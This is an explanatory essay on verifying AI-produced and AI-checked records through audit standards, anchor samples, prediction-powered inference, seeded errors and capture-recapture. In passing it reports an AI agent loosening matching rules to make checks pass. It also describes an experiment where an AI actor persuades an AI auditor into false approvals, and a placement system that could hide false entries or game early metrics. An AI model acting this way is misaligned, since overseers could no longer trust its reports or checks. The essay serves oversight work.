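There is reason to doubt the precision target, even though it came from a respectable outside body. Tam's first rule is to set the target before testing. He had required regional estimates with a relative error of no more than 8%, and the census test showed that the method could not reduce the sample at that level. He then adopted the Bureau's published cut-off of 25%, which allowed the method to cut the sample by 90%, from 42,018 people to 4,203. The old target had no outside basis, and Tam reported the change openly, but he looked for a better standard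 after getting an unwelcome result with the first. This is similar to the case of the reconciling agent, which had a decent reason each time it loosened its matching rules.

The correction in the last row of the table concerned the method's 95% intervals. For employment in New South Wales, they contained the true value in only 35 of 50 samples (70%). Tam traced the fault to a shared regression that fitted the state badly, so he gave each state its own starting level. On the same 50 samples, the intervals then contained the true value 98% of the time. But he had devised the correction from those samples, so he drew 50 new ones and fitted the corrected model with the Python program. The intervals contained the true value in 43 of the new samples (86%).

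Tam reads this as support for the correction. He calculates that the true rate probably lies between 73% and 94%, which is just short of the 95% target, although he writes that the range contains it. If the true rate were 95%, a given region would score 43 or lower only about once in a hundred tries, and the Northern Territory also scored 43. With eight regions, one low score might be bad luck, but two are harder to explain that way. The correction clearly helped, since the first figure was 70%, but the new samples suggest that it did not remove the whole problem. The stronger check was valuable because it gave a worse result than the samples Tam had already used.

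The checking tools also had to be checked. An early version of the script for the census test used an invented figure for the effect of the sample design and treated a partly synthetic variable as observed data. Tam removed both before drawing any conclusion about the method.

Song's results only partly fit Tam's ranking. GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer overall than a new session of Claude, but it scored lower on code, which is the kind of work Tam's assistant was doing. An office that followed the ranking mechanically and chose a weak model from another company might get a worse check.

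### When the audited system can reply

A reviewer can start out independent on all of Song's dimensions and lose some of that independence during the review. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a blog post, reports an experiment on how this can happen. The experiment used 150 invented cases about procurement, requests for special access, and disclosure of an AI model's weaknesses before release. In every case, an AI "actor" had some evidence for its decision but not enough to meet the stated policy.

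In the experiment, the actor wrote up its decision, and an AI auditor gave a first verdict in private. In most versions, the actor could then respond. The auditor gave a final verdict, and a scorer judged whether the actor had supplied any new admissible evidence. The post counts a case as "persuasion-induced false compliance" if the auditor objected at first, received no new evidence, and then approved the decision anyway, with or without caveats.

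In one case, a model had passed its overall test but performed poorly for a group of small businesses. The policy required the developer to disclose such a weakness or have an approved remedy. The auditor noticed that the developer had done neither. The actor conceded part of the point and suggested that approval with a disclosure and follow-up testing would be reasonable. Replies of this kind changed the verdict in about one case in eight.

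Without a reply from the actor, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. With replies, the rate of wrong approvals caused by persuasion was 12%. It fell to 4% when the auditor was reminded to stay independent and not to accept confidence, urgency or a polished explanation in place of evidence. The remaining failures were all in cases about disclosing a model's weaknesses, especially when the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and so knew which objection to answer.

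These small numbers come from a blog post that has not been peer-reviewed. The post does not name the models or give the number of cases behind the 12% and the 4%. If each figure came from 25 cases, the reminder would have changed the outcome in two of them. The zero is also less decisive than it looks, since an auditor that wrongly approved 12% of cases on average would wrongly approve none of 25 about 4% of the time.

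The design is also limited because every case lacked sufficient evidence, so an auditor that ignored all replies would have scored perfectly. In practice, replies are sometimes right, and if the placement system tells the reviewer that a missing employer files its payroll under a parent company's name, the reviewer should look there. The experiment can't show how many correct explanations an auditor would reject if it weren't allowed to change its mind.

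Strange Loop Canon considers a rule meant to keep the useful replies. If the auditor objects that a required condition lacks support, it can approve the decision later only if the actor supplies evidence for that condition, or if the auditor drops the condition and explains why. For the placement programme, a payroll record from the parent company would satisfy this rule, but a promise to follow up next quarter would not. The post calls the rule extremely strict, because a new analysis of old facts can be a good reason to change a verdict.

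Replacing the auditor with another company's model would not obviously solve the problem, since the new auditor would read the same reply. The board could do more by setting the order of events so that it keeps the first verdict and sees both side by side.

### Can auditors rely on records that AI prepared?

Accountants have begun to argue about the same problem in ordinary audits. Accounting Today's *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why* opens one side of an exchange. Its argument runs as follows:

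1. An auditor must be independent of the organisation under audit, have unrestricted access to its records, and apply a standard set by an outside authority.
2. The company that builds an AI system decides what "reliable" means for it, trains it to meet that definition, tests whether it does, and reports the result.
3. Nobody has therefore verified the system's reliability under the three conditions in the first step.
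4. What the system says about its own reliability has the same standing as a manager's assurance that the accounts are correct, which an auditor must test.
5. An accountant who signs off on work that the system prepared is relying on an unverified tool, and remains liable if it omits something important, invents a source, or gives different answers to the same question.

The fourth step is the strongest, but it also undermines some of the article's own evidence. The author asked AI models whether anyone could verify their reliability and reports their answer that nobody fully could. If a chatbot's statements about its own reliability are weak evidence, then so is that answer.

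The step from the third point to the fifth is weaker. The article calls the present arrangement a "closed loop", but the developer of the AI system is not the client. Auditors also do not usually need a certificate for whoever kept the client's books. If a bank confirms directly that an account holds $40 million, it hardly matters whether a clerk or a language model entered that figure in the ledger.

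On that basis, the opposing side in the exchange argues that auditors can test records assembled by AI in the same way as those from any accounting system. Auditors already deal with careless clerks and faulty software. They compare entries with invoices, contracts and letters from third parties, and a false entry should fail these tests whoever made it. Existing rules also cover the auditor's own software. CalCPA, a Californian accountancy body, cites the American evidence standard AU-C 500 when it tells auditors to find out whether a tool calculates exactly or produces probable answers before they rely on its output.

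Neither position covers the case where a client and its auditor use the same model. Suppose a company has 200 sales contracts that let the customer cancel, and its AI system overlooks the clause in 10% of them, so the company records revenue too early on 20 contracts. The auditor's AI tool also overlooks such clauses 10% of the time. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the tool will miss two of the 20. If the tool runs on the same model and repeats 80% of the client's mistakes, it will miss 16.

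The certificate called for in Accounting Today would not show this. An outside examiner with full access could correctly certify in both cases that the model overlooks 10% of cancellation clauses.

An AI model may be the one "testing the records", which the opposing position does not take into account. In the example, the contracts are real and reached the auditor unaltered, so the evidence is sound, but two copies of one model misread it. The ordinary tests work as well as before if a person reads the contracts or the customers confirm the terms.

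It is unclear how often auditors and clients use the same model, but they have more and more opportunity to do so. EY has announced that it is using Microsoft's AI platform to build AI agents into the system it uses for 160,000 audits, and many of its clients probably buy services from Microsoft too. An auditor and client on the same platform may still use different models, or give the same model very different instructions.

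### What the FRC and IAASB ask of auditors

In March 2026, the FRC published guidance on generative and agentic AI, which it describes as the first of its kind from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). The FRC says the guidance records good practice and was not written in response to known failures. The human auditor remains accountable for the audit, whatever tools the firm uses.

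The FRC's guidance lists review by a second AI system among many ways to reduce errors, but does not require it and leaves the choice to the firm's professional judgement. A different model may have different abilities and biases, according to the FRC, and may therefore notice what the first one missed. The FRC also accepts that the same model can provide "meaningful review" if its instructions give it new priorities. Song's experiment gives this some support, because Claude found errors that Claude had planted, but reviewing in a new session was little better than reviewing in the old one.

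The FRC also warns that when AI components work together, one may magnify another's small errors, and information can become distorted as it passes along a chain even if every component works properly. It suggests adding review points within the chain and using simple rule-based programs to check whether an output cites its sources or whether its figures add up.

How much human checking remains depends on what the tool is for. In one of the guidance's worked examples, a tool summarises the minutes of board meetings, and the imagined firm requires its auditors to read the minutes themselves. In another, a tool reads a client's contracts and selects the risky ones for detailed testing. No person reviews the tool's decision on each contract, and the firm relies mainly on how the tool performed before release, when specialists tested it on many kinds of contract.

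Those tests would have the same limitation as the certificate. They could show that the contract tool overlooks 10% of cancellation clauses, but not that it overlooks 80% of those a particular client's system has already missed. The guidance describes risks to audit quality from deficient output, misuse of output and methods that break auditing standards, but does not include a model shared with the client among them. A firm could treat a shared model as a cause of deficient output, but it would have to identify that risk itself.

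To measure the overlap, a firm could collect contracts that a common model had misread and count how many its own tool also got wrong. It could also ask each client which models had prepared the records. If a client had used the same model as the firm's tool, the auditors could switch models for that client or read more of the contracts themselves.

The international standard-setter, the IAASB, has moved more slowly. In February 2026, it summarised roundtables with 243 participants, who thought its quality management standards were sound but wanted more practical help applying them to AI (IAASB, 2026). It responded with four guides. According to a notice from ISCA, Singapore's accountancy body, the first was announced on 11 November 2026.

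The first guide explains what counts as an AI-enabled tool, describes the tool's life cycle, covers how firms identify and assess the risks, and divides responsibility for the tool's quality between the audit firm and the team on each audit. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) stresses that the guide is not binding and adds no requirements to the existing standards. The guide therefore creates no new duty to have AI output reviewed, whether by a person or a different model.

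According to IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*, the second guide will cover what firms do before they release a tool, and should appear in January or February 2027. The third, on use and oversight during an audit, is due in April or May, and the fourth, on monitoring after release, in July or August. The board's outline does not mention cases where the auditor and client use the same model. The third guide would be the best place to cover them, because the audit team can ask what software the client uses, while a firm that tests a tool centrally can't know this for every client.

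Part of the difficulty is that guidance tends to treat the two uses of AI separately. AUASB's *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025), for example, covers the AI tools that auditors use and the AI that clients use to produce financial information as distinct topics. If an auditor and a client use the same model, it falls under both topics, but the auditor could follow sensible advice on each without ever comparing the two systems.

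### When a developer's models rate its own research

AI developers face a version of the same problem when they report on themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published an index of how much of its AI research its models lead. Anthropic notes that its models also made the ratings. Taken alone, these ratings would fall at or near the bottom of Tam's ranking, since the same developer made both the systems that did the work and the systems that judged it.

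A biased rater can distort the level of an index much more than its trend. In a made-up example, models lead 10% of a company's projects in one month and 20% six months later, but the rater also wrongly credits them with leading a tenth of the other projects. The index would be 19% and then 28%. Both figures are too high, but the rise of nine points is close to the true rise of ten.

The trend is less reliable if the rater changes. If a newer model makes the second set of ratings and wrongly credits the models with a quarter of the other projects, the index rises from 19% to 40%, and more than half of the apparent growth comes from the change of rater. Using the same model every month would remove that part of the error. To correct the level, people who did not work on the projects would have to rate some of them from the original records, because a summary written by one of the models might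 overstate what the models did.

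## Using a small independent sample to test an AI cross-check

The placement board can test its AI cross-check by choosing a few hundred of the 100,000 people at random and finding out directly, without the AI systems under test, whether each one started work. Cases checked this way form an *anchor sample*. The sample is too small to correct every ledger entry, but the board can use it to estimate how often the cross-check is wrong and in which direction.

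### Drawing the sample

The sample has to be random because the board wants to apply what it learns to entries it never checks. If it phones 400 people at the largest employer, which keeps tidy payroll records, it learns only how well the check works there. The margin of error depends almost entirely on the number of calls, so 400 would give about the same margin even for a ledger of ten million entries.

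Choosing 20 employers at random and phoning 20 people at each would be cheaper, but people at the same firm tend to have similar outcomes. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, the formula for the effective number of checks gives about 6.9 for each group of 20, so the 400 calls are worth about 138 independent ones.

Someone other than the placement system must draw the sample. If three quarters of the entries are true, the system has 75,000 true ones to choose from and could offer 400 of them. The board also needs phone numbers from another source, since Peregrine's auditors got a false confirmation by writing to an address the client had supplied.

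The system must not have access to the selection in advance either. If it had the list, it could remove the 100 or so false entries among the 400 and leave the other 24,900 false entries in place, and the board would find no errors. The simplest precaution is to copy the finished ledger, draw the names from the copy, and keep the list private until the calls are over.

### Correcting the AI's figure

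Suppose the AI cross-check confirms 90% of the 100,000 placements. The board then reaches 400 people from a random sample and compares their answers with the AI's verdicts.

| | AI confirmed | AI did not confirm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started work | 296 | 4 | 300 |
| Did not start work | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Total | 360 | 40 | 400 |

The board could ignore the AI and report that 75% of the sample started work. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use both sources, which builds on older methods from survey sampling. It takes the AI's average over all cases and adds the average gap between the truth and the AI in the sample:

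corrected rate = AI rate over all entries + average of (truth − AI verdict) in the sample.

A placement counts as 1 if the cross-check confirms it and 0 if not, and its true status counts as 1 or 0 in the same way. The gap is the true value minus the cross-check's value, so it is −1 for each of the 64 wrong confirmations, +1 for each of the four wrong rejections, and 0 for the other 332 cases. The average gap is −60/400, or −15 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 90% − 15%, or 75%.

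With *n* sampled cases and *N* cases that have only an AI verdict, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the gaps / *n* + variance of the AI verdicts / *N*).

For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance of the gaps is the share of cases where the AI is wrong minus the square of the average gap. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same expression and shows that the corrected rate is unbiased for samples of any size. Here the variance is 0.17 − 0.15², or 0.1475. Dividing by 400 gives 0.00037. The second term adds almost nothing because *N* is very large, so the margin is 3.8 points.

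| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdicts alone | 90% | ±0.2 points |
| 400 contacts alone | 75% | ±4.2 points |
| Both, with the correction | 75% | ±3.8 points |

The first row looks the most precise but is wrong by 15 points. Its margin covers only chance variation in the AI's verdicts, not their bias. The 100,000 verdicts reduce the margin of the direct contacts by less than half a point. The board could have achieved the same reduction with about 107 more calls.

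A more accurate cross-check would have saved many more calls. If the AI had wrongly passed four people in the sample and wrongly rejected four others, the margin would have been about 1.4 points, and the board would have needed about 3,600 calls to match it.

If the AI is poor enough, the correction can make an estimate worse, because it adds the AI's noise to the sample's. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by weighting the AI data by how informative they are, so the result is essentially never less precise than the sample alone. In the placement example, the best weight is 0.72. Suppose that, by luck, the AI had confirmed 92.5% of the sampled people instead of 90%. Such a sample would contain too many true placements and give about 76.8% on average. The full correction would subtract 2.5 points and overshoot to 74.3%, while 0.72 of it would bring the figure back to 75%. The weighting lowers the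 margin of error only from 3.8 to 3.7 points.

Besides correcting the total, the sample lets the board measure how reliable the AI's check is. The AI passed 64 of the 100 false entries and 296 of the 300 true ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that an entry is true by only about 1.5. Of the 40 entries it rejected, 36 were false. The board therefore shouldn't rely on a pass, but it has good reason to investigate the roughly 10,000 entries the AI rejected.

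### What the correction assumes

The method needs no assumption about how the AI works, but the people in the sample must come from the same population as everyone else, and the AI must not have learned from the sample. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) used house prices that a model had predicted from satellite images to test what happens when an analyst breaks either rule. When they used the same houses to train the model and to correct it, the model's errors looked smaller than they were, and the confidence intervals were too narrow.

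The board would make this mistake if it used the 400 answers to improve the cross-check and then tested the new version on the same people. It would need a fresh sample for that test. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) took this precaution with its own AI judge. It used 540 hand-labelled cases to tune the judge's instructions and kept another 108 out of the tuning.

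Missing answers are harder to avoid. If the board draws 500 names, reaches 400 people and finds that 300 of them started work, the share of all 500 who started work could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. People who never got the job may well be less willing to talk about it. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of a missing answer depends on the answer itself, every method they tried was biased, including the one that used no AI. Calling back at different times or visiting some of the missing 100 would improve the estimate more than phoning 100 new people, even though new people are usually easier to reach.

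### How many direct checks an AI judge can save

In the example, the AI's verdicts made 400 contacts worth about 530. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how large this saving can be. Let ρ be the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the truth. Their theorem states that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the direct checks by more than

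1 / (1 − ρ²),

however many AI verdicts it has. In the placement example ρ² is 0.25, so the limit is about 1.33.

A second theorem covers a judge no more accurate than the system it judges. Let *b* be the share of the system's answers that are right, and *a* the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the truth. If 0.5 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the AI's verdicts can at most double the effective number of direct checks.

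Suppose 95% of the placement system's entries are true, and a checking AI correctly classifies 95% of the true entries and 95% of the false ones. Of 10,000 entries, 500 are false, and the checker rejects 475 of them. But it also rejects 475 of the 9,500 true entries, so half its rejections are mistakes. Combining 400 calls with this checker would give an estimate about as precise as one from 724 calls alone.

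The second theorem does not apply to the original example because the AI judge was more accurate than the ledger: its verdicts were right in 83% of cases, while only 75% of the ledger was true. A more general version covers judges that make fewer mistakes than the system they check. Under that version, a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could multiply the value of the direct checks by as much as 20. The cross-check made about two thirds as many mistakes as the ledger, so the limit was 2.9, but the actual factor was only 1.33 because most of its mistakes were false passes.

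The theorems assume yes-or-no scores, an ordinary random sample, and a method that treats the AI as a black box. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for one standard method when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts. They also tested the limit on two datasets, one of multiple-choice questions and one of human preferences between chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no scores, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but the theorems don't depend on which models are used.

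When a developer uses an existing model to evaluate a newer and better one, the AI judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, so a test that needed 1,000 will still need at least 500. The limit has exceptions, such as when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Sampling more heavily from some groups of cases can also help a little. The limit also applies to poorly instructed human workers, whose majority vote may be less accurate than the model they are judging.

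An AI can agree with the direct checks at a high rate and still provide no information about which entries are true. If 90% of entries are true, a check that passes 90% of entries at random has the right pass rate and agrees with the truth 82% of the time. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows a related problem in research, where a judge with "substantial agreement" with human raters would have led to a false finding. Arawjo suggests that AI labels are worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and that a judge is too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The placement cross-check, at 0.25, falls between these thresholds.

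*The RAT* (2026), a study of AI systems that look up documents before answering, added an AI judge's verdicts to 200 cases that people had labelled. The judge rarely rejected a success but passed many failures, much like the placement cross-check. *The RAT* concludes that large numbers of AI labels like these cannot replace even a modest number of human ones.

### Planting known errors

The anchor sample contained 100 false entries, enough to estimate the AI's false-pass rate at 64%, plus or minus about nine percentage points. If only 1% of the ledger were false, 400 calls would turn up about four false entries, and the estimate would be little better than a guess. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares ordinary random checks with tests of an AI judge on cases known to be right or wrong, but leaves out the effort of finding those cases.

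*Seeded errors* reduce that cost. The board writes false records, mixes them with the real ones, and counts how many pass. It must keep a private list of the false records so that it can remove them afterwards. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), a researcher named Mills developed the technique for software in 1972. One member of a team planted errors in a program, and another looked for them without knowing what they were.

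Mills also used the result to estimate how many real errors remained. If the tester finds 40 of 50 planted errors and 24 real ones, the tester's success rate is 80%, which suggests 30 real errors in total and six still to find. But if the real errors are harder to find and the tester catches only 40% of them, there are 60 in total and 36 remain.

The same thing could happen to the placement board. Suppose it plants 200 invented people, and the AI passes only 20 of them. That suggests a false-pass rate of 10%, when the true rate for the ledger's own errors is 64%. The invented people had no contact with any employer, so the AI found no payroll record for them. Most of the ledger's own false entries are accepted offers, which do have payroll records. The board could have planted such cases only if somebody had thought of them.

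Experience with software fits this example. The spreadsheet paper cites evidence that seeding errors has given good estimates of how many easy errors remain but poor estimates for hard errors. It also cites evidence that people who plant errors may overlook kinds that occur naturally. Having an AI plant them adds another risk, because it might not produce the kinds of errors that a related model tends to miss.

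Researchers can test a method that relies on planted errors by including natural errors as well. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) had an AI agent plant nine defects in each of 47 design documents. A separate test used 11 older documents, each with a real defect that developers had later corrected. The separate test helps, but 11 defects are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and defects that developers eventually noticed may be easier to find than those they never noticed.

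A planted-error score also measures only whether the reviewer found the planted error. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, a change to the review process did not reduce detection of planted defects in any of 24 comparisons. The study warns that other valid findings could still have disappeared, since the score does not count them.

Two inspectors can also estimate how many errors they missed from how much their findings overlap, without planting any errors. If one finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 are the same, there are probably 60 × 50 / 30, or 100, in total. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses this method, called capture-recapture. It assumes that one inspector finding an error doesn't change the chance that the other finds it, which is often untrue of AI reviewers. In the experiment with 150 planted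 errors, the formula would have predicted 17 missed errors based on what Claude and GPT-5.4 found, but there were 65.

The board can use both methods, starting with its 400 calls. The calls would reveal people who accepted an offer but never started work, even if nobody had predicted that the AI would get these cases wrong, because the caller only asks whether the person started. The board could then plant 200 cases of that kind to measure the AI's error rate on them more precisely.

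### Rare failures

Suppose that one placement in 1,000 involves something much worse than a false entry, such as an employer that takes people's passports. A random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing no such case. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the board needs a sample size *n* for which

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives 2,995 people. Even then, finding exactly one case would tell the board little about the rate. The 95% interval would run from about one in 118,000 to one in 540.

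A board that can't afford 3,000 interviews could contact more of the people who seem at risk. *Metric Match* (2026) describes the general method, importance sampling, which selects informative cases more often and then gives them less weight to keep the estimate unbiased.

An AI might flag 2,000 of the 100,000 entries as risky, including 90 of the 100 serious cases. If the board interviews 200 people from the flagged group, it can expect to find nine cases, and it counts each as ten when it estimates the total. Interviewing 200 people chosen at random from all the entries would probably find none.

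The check is weak for the other 98,000 entries, which contain the ten cases the AI overlooked. If the board also interviews 200 people from this group, it has about a 2% chance of finding one of the ten. These may be the most important cases for judging the AI, because it can't detect them. The board needs a second source of leads that doesn't depend on the AI, such as a complaints line or labour inspectors' reports.

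### Slow outcomes and outcomes nobody can judge

Suppose the board wants to know how many people will still have work in five years. Nobody can establish that now, even for one person. The board could test the AI's forecasts on people placed five years ago, provided the AI had not seen what happened to them. If the AI predicted that 80% would still be working and 70% were, the board could lower the new forecast by ten percentage points.

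That correction assumes today's placements resemble the old ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some differences between the two groups, but only if the analyst knows how the groups differ. The assumption is especially doubtful if the placement system has since learned to improve an early measure, such as employment after six months. It might choose jobs that last seven months, which would raise the forecast and lower the actual result. The board can at least start following a random sample now and replace the old correction when the first results arrive.

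Some outcomes can never be observed in a single case. Nobody can know whether a particular participant would have found work without the programme, so the board cannot check the AI's judgement about that person. It can still measure the programme's average effect by making a random half of the eligible applicants wait a year. If 75% of those who entered the programme have work at the end of the year, compared with 60% of those who waited, the programme raised employment by about 15 percentage points. The board can then compare the AI's estimate of the average effect with this figure.

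An experiment won't help with every question. Suppose an AI writes long safety assessments of factories, and even experts can't reliably tell a sound assessment from one that is merely convincing. If three quarters are sound, and experts approve 95% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones, they will approve 81% overall. An anchor sample of their opinions would move the AI's figure towards 81%, and a larger sample would only narrow the margin of error around that wrong number. The board would do better to look for a part of the claim that people can test, for example by checking whether a valve closes at the pressure stated in the assessment.

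### Checkers who use AI

The anchor sample has to come from outside the AI systems, but people hired to supply human answers often use AI themselves, as the studies of online workers found. Suppose that callers reach only 70% of the 400 people and, for the other 30%, copy the AI's verdict and record it as an interview. If those 30% are otherwise typical, the recorded rate is

0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 90% = 79.5%.

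Copied answers always agree with the AI, so they shrink the gap between the AI and the supposed truth from 15 points to 10.5. This makes the AI look more accurate and the correction 30% too small. The margin of error also falls, from 3.8 points to 3.2, so the estimate looks more precise. The board would report 79.5%, give or take 3.2 points, a range that excludes the true 75%.

An anchor can also openly include AI labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested AI judges on 54 software projects. Human experts had scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores had labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

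A person can be influenced by the AI without copying it. The annotators in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* worked without seeing the AI judge's scores or the names of the models. The placement board could similarly give its callers only a name and a phone number. It could also record the calls and have a second person call some of the same people, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings.

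### Does every anchor need its own check?

A sceptic can object that if every source needs another to confirm it, the board can never finish checking. The board checks the ledger with an AI, the AI with callers, and the callers with a second round of calls, but somebody could still ask who checks the second round.

An anchor can be useful without being perfect, though the objection is right that no anchor is beyond doubt. Suppose callers record the wrong answer for 5% of people, at random and in both directions. If the true rate is 75%, they will report about 72.5% on average, an error of 2.5 points compared with the AI's 15. The callers can improve on the AI despite their mistakes because those mistakes are unrelated to how the AI read the contract.

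The rechecks can also be smaller. If callers invented 10% of the 400 interviews, a supervisor who phones 40 of the people and asks whether anyone called before has a 98.5% chance of finding at least one invented interview. If callers invented 2%, the chance is only 55%, but those interviews could shift the overall rate by no more than two points. The board can stop checking when the errors that might remain are too small to change its decision. If it would continue the programme at any rate above 60%, an error of two points in an estimate of 75% doesn't matter.

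Adding more checks that use the same kind of source doesn't have this effect. Twenty AI checkers that all count accepted offers as placements could miss all 64 false passes, while a phone call to any one of those 64 people would reveal that that person never started work.

The regress is much more serious when people cannot make such a call. In Christiano's factory story, machines supplied every new check. Phoning a random sample of customers to ask whether their widgets arrived would have been an independent check, but only if humans still bought the widgets and could tell what they had received.
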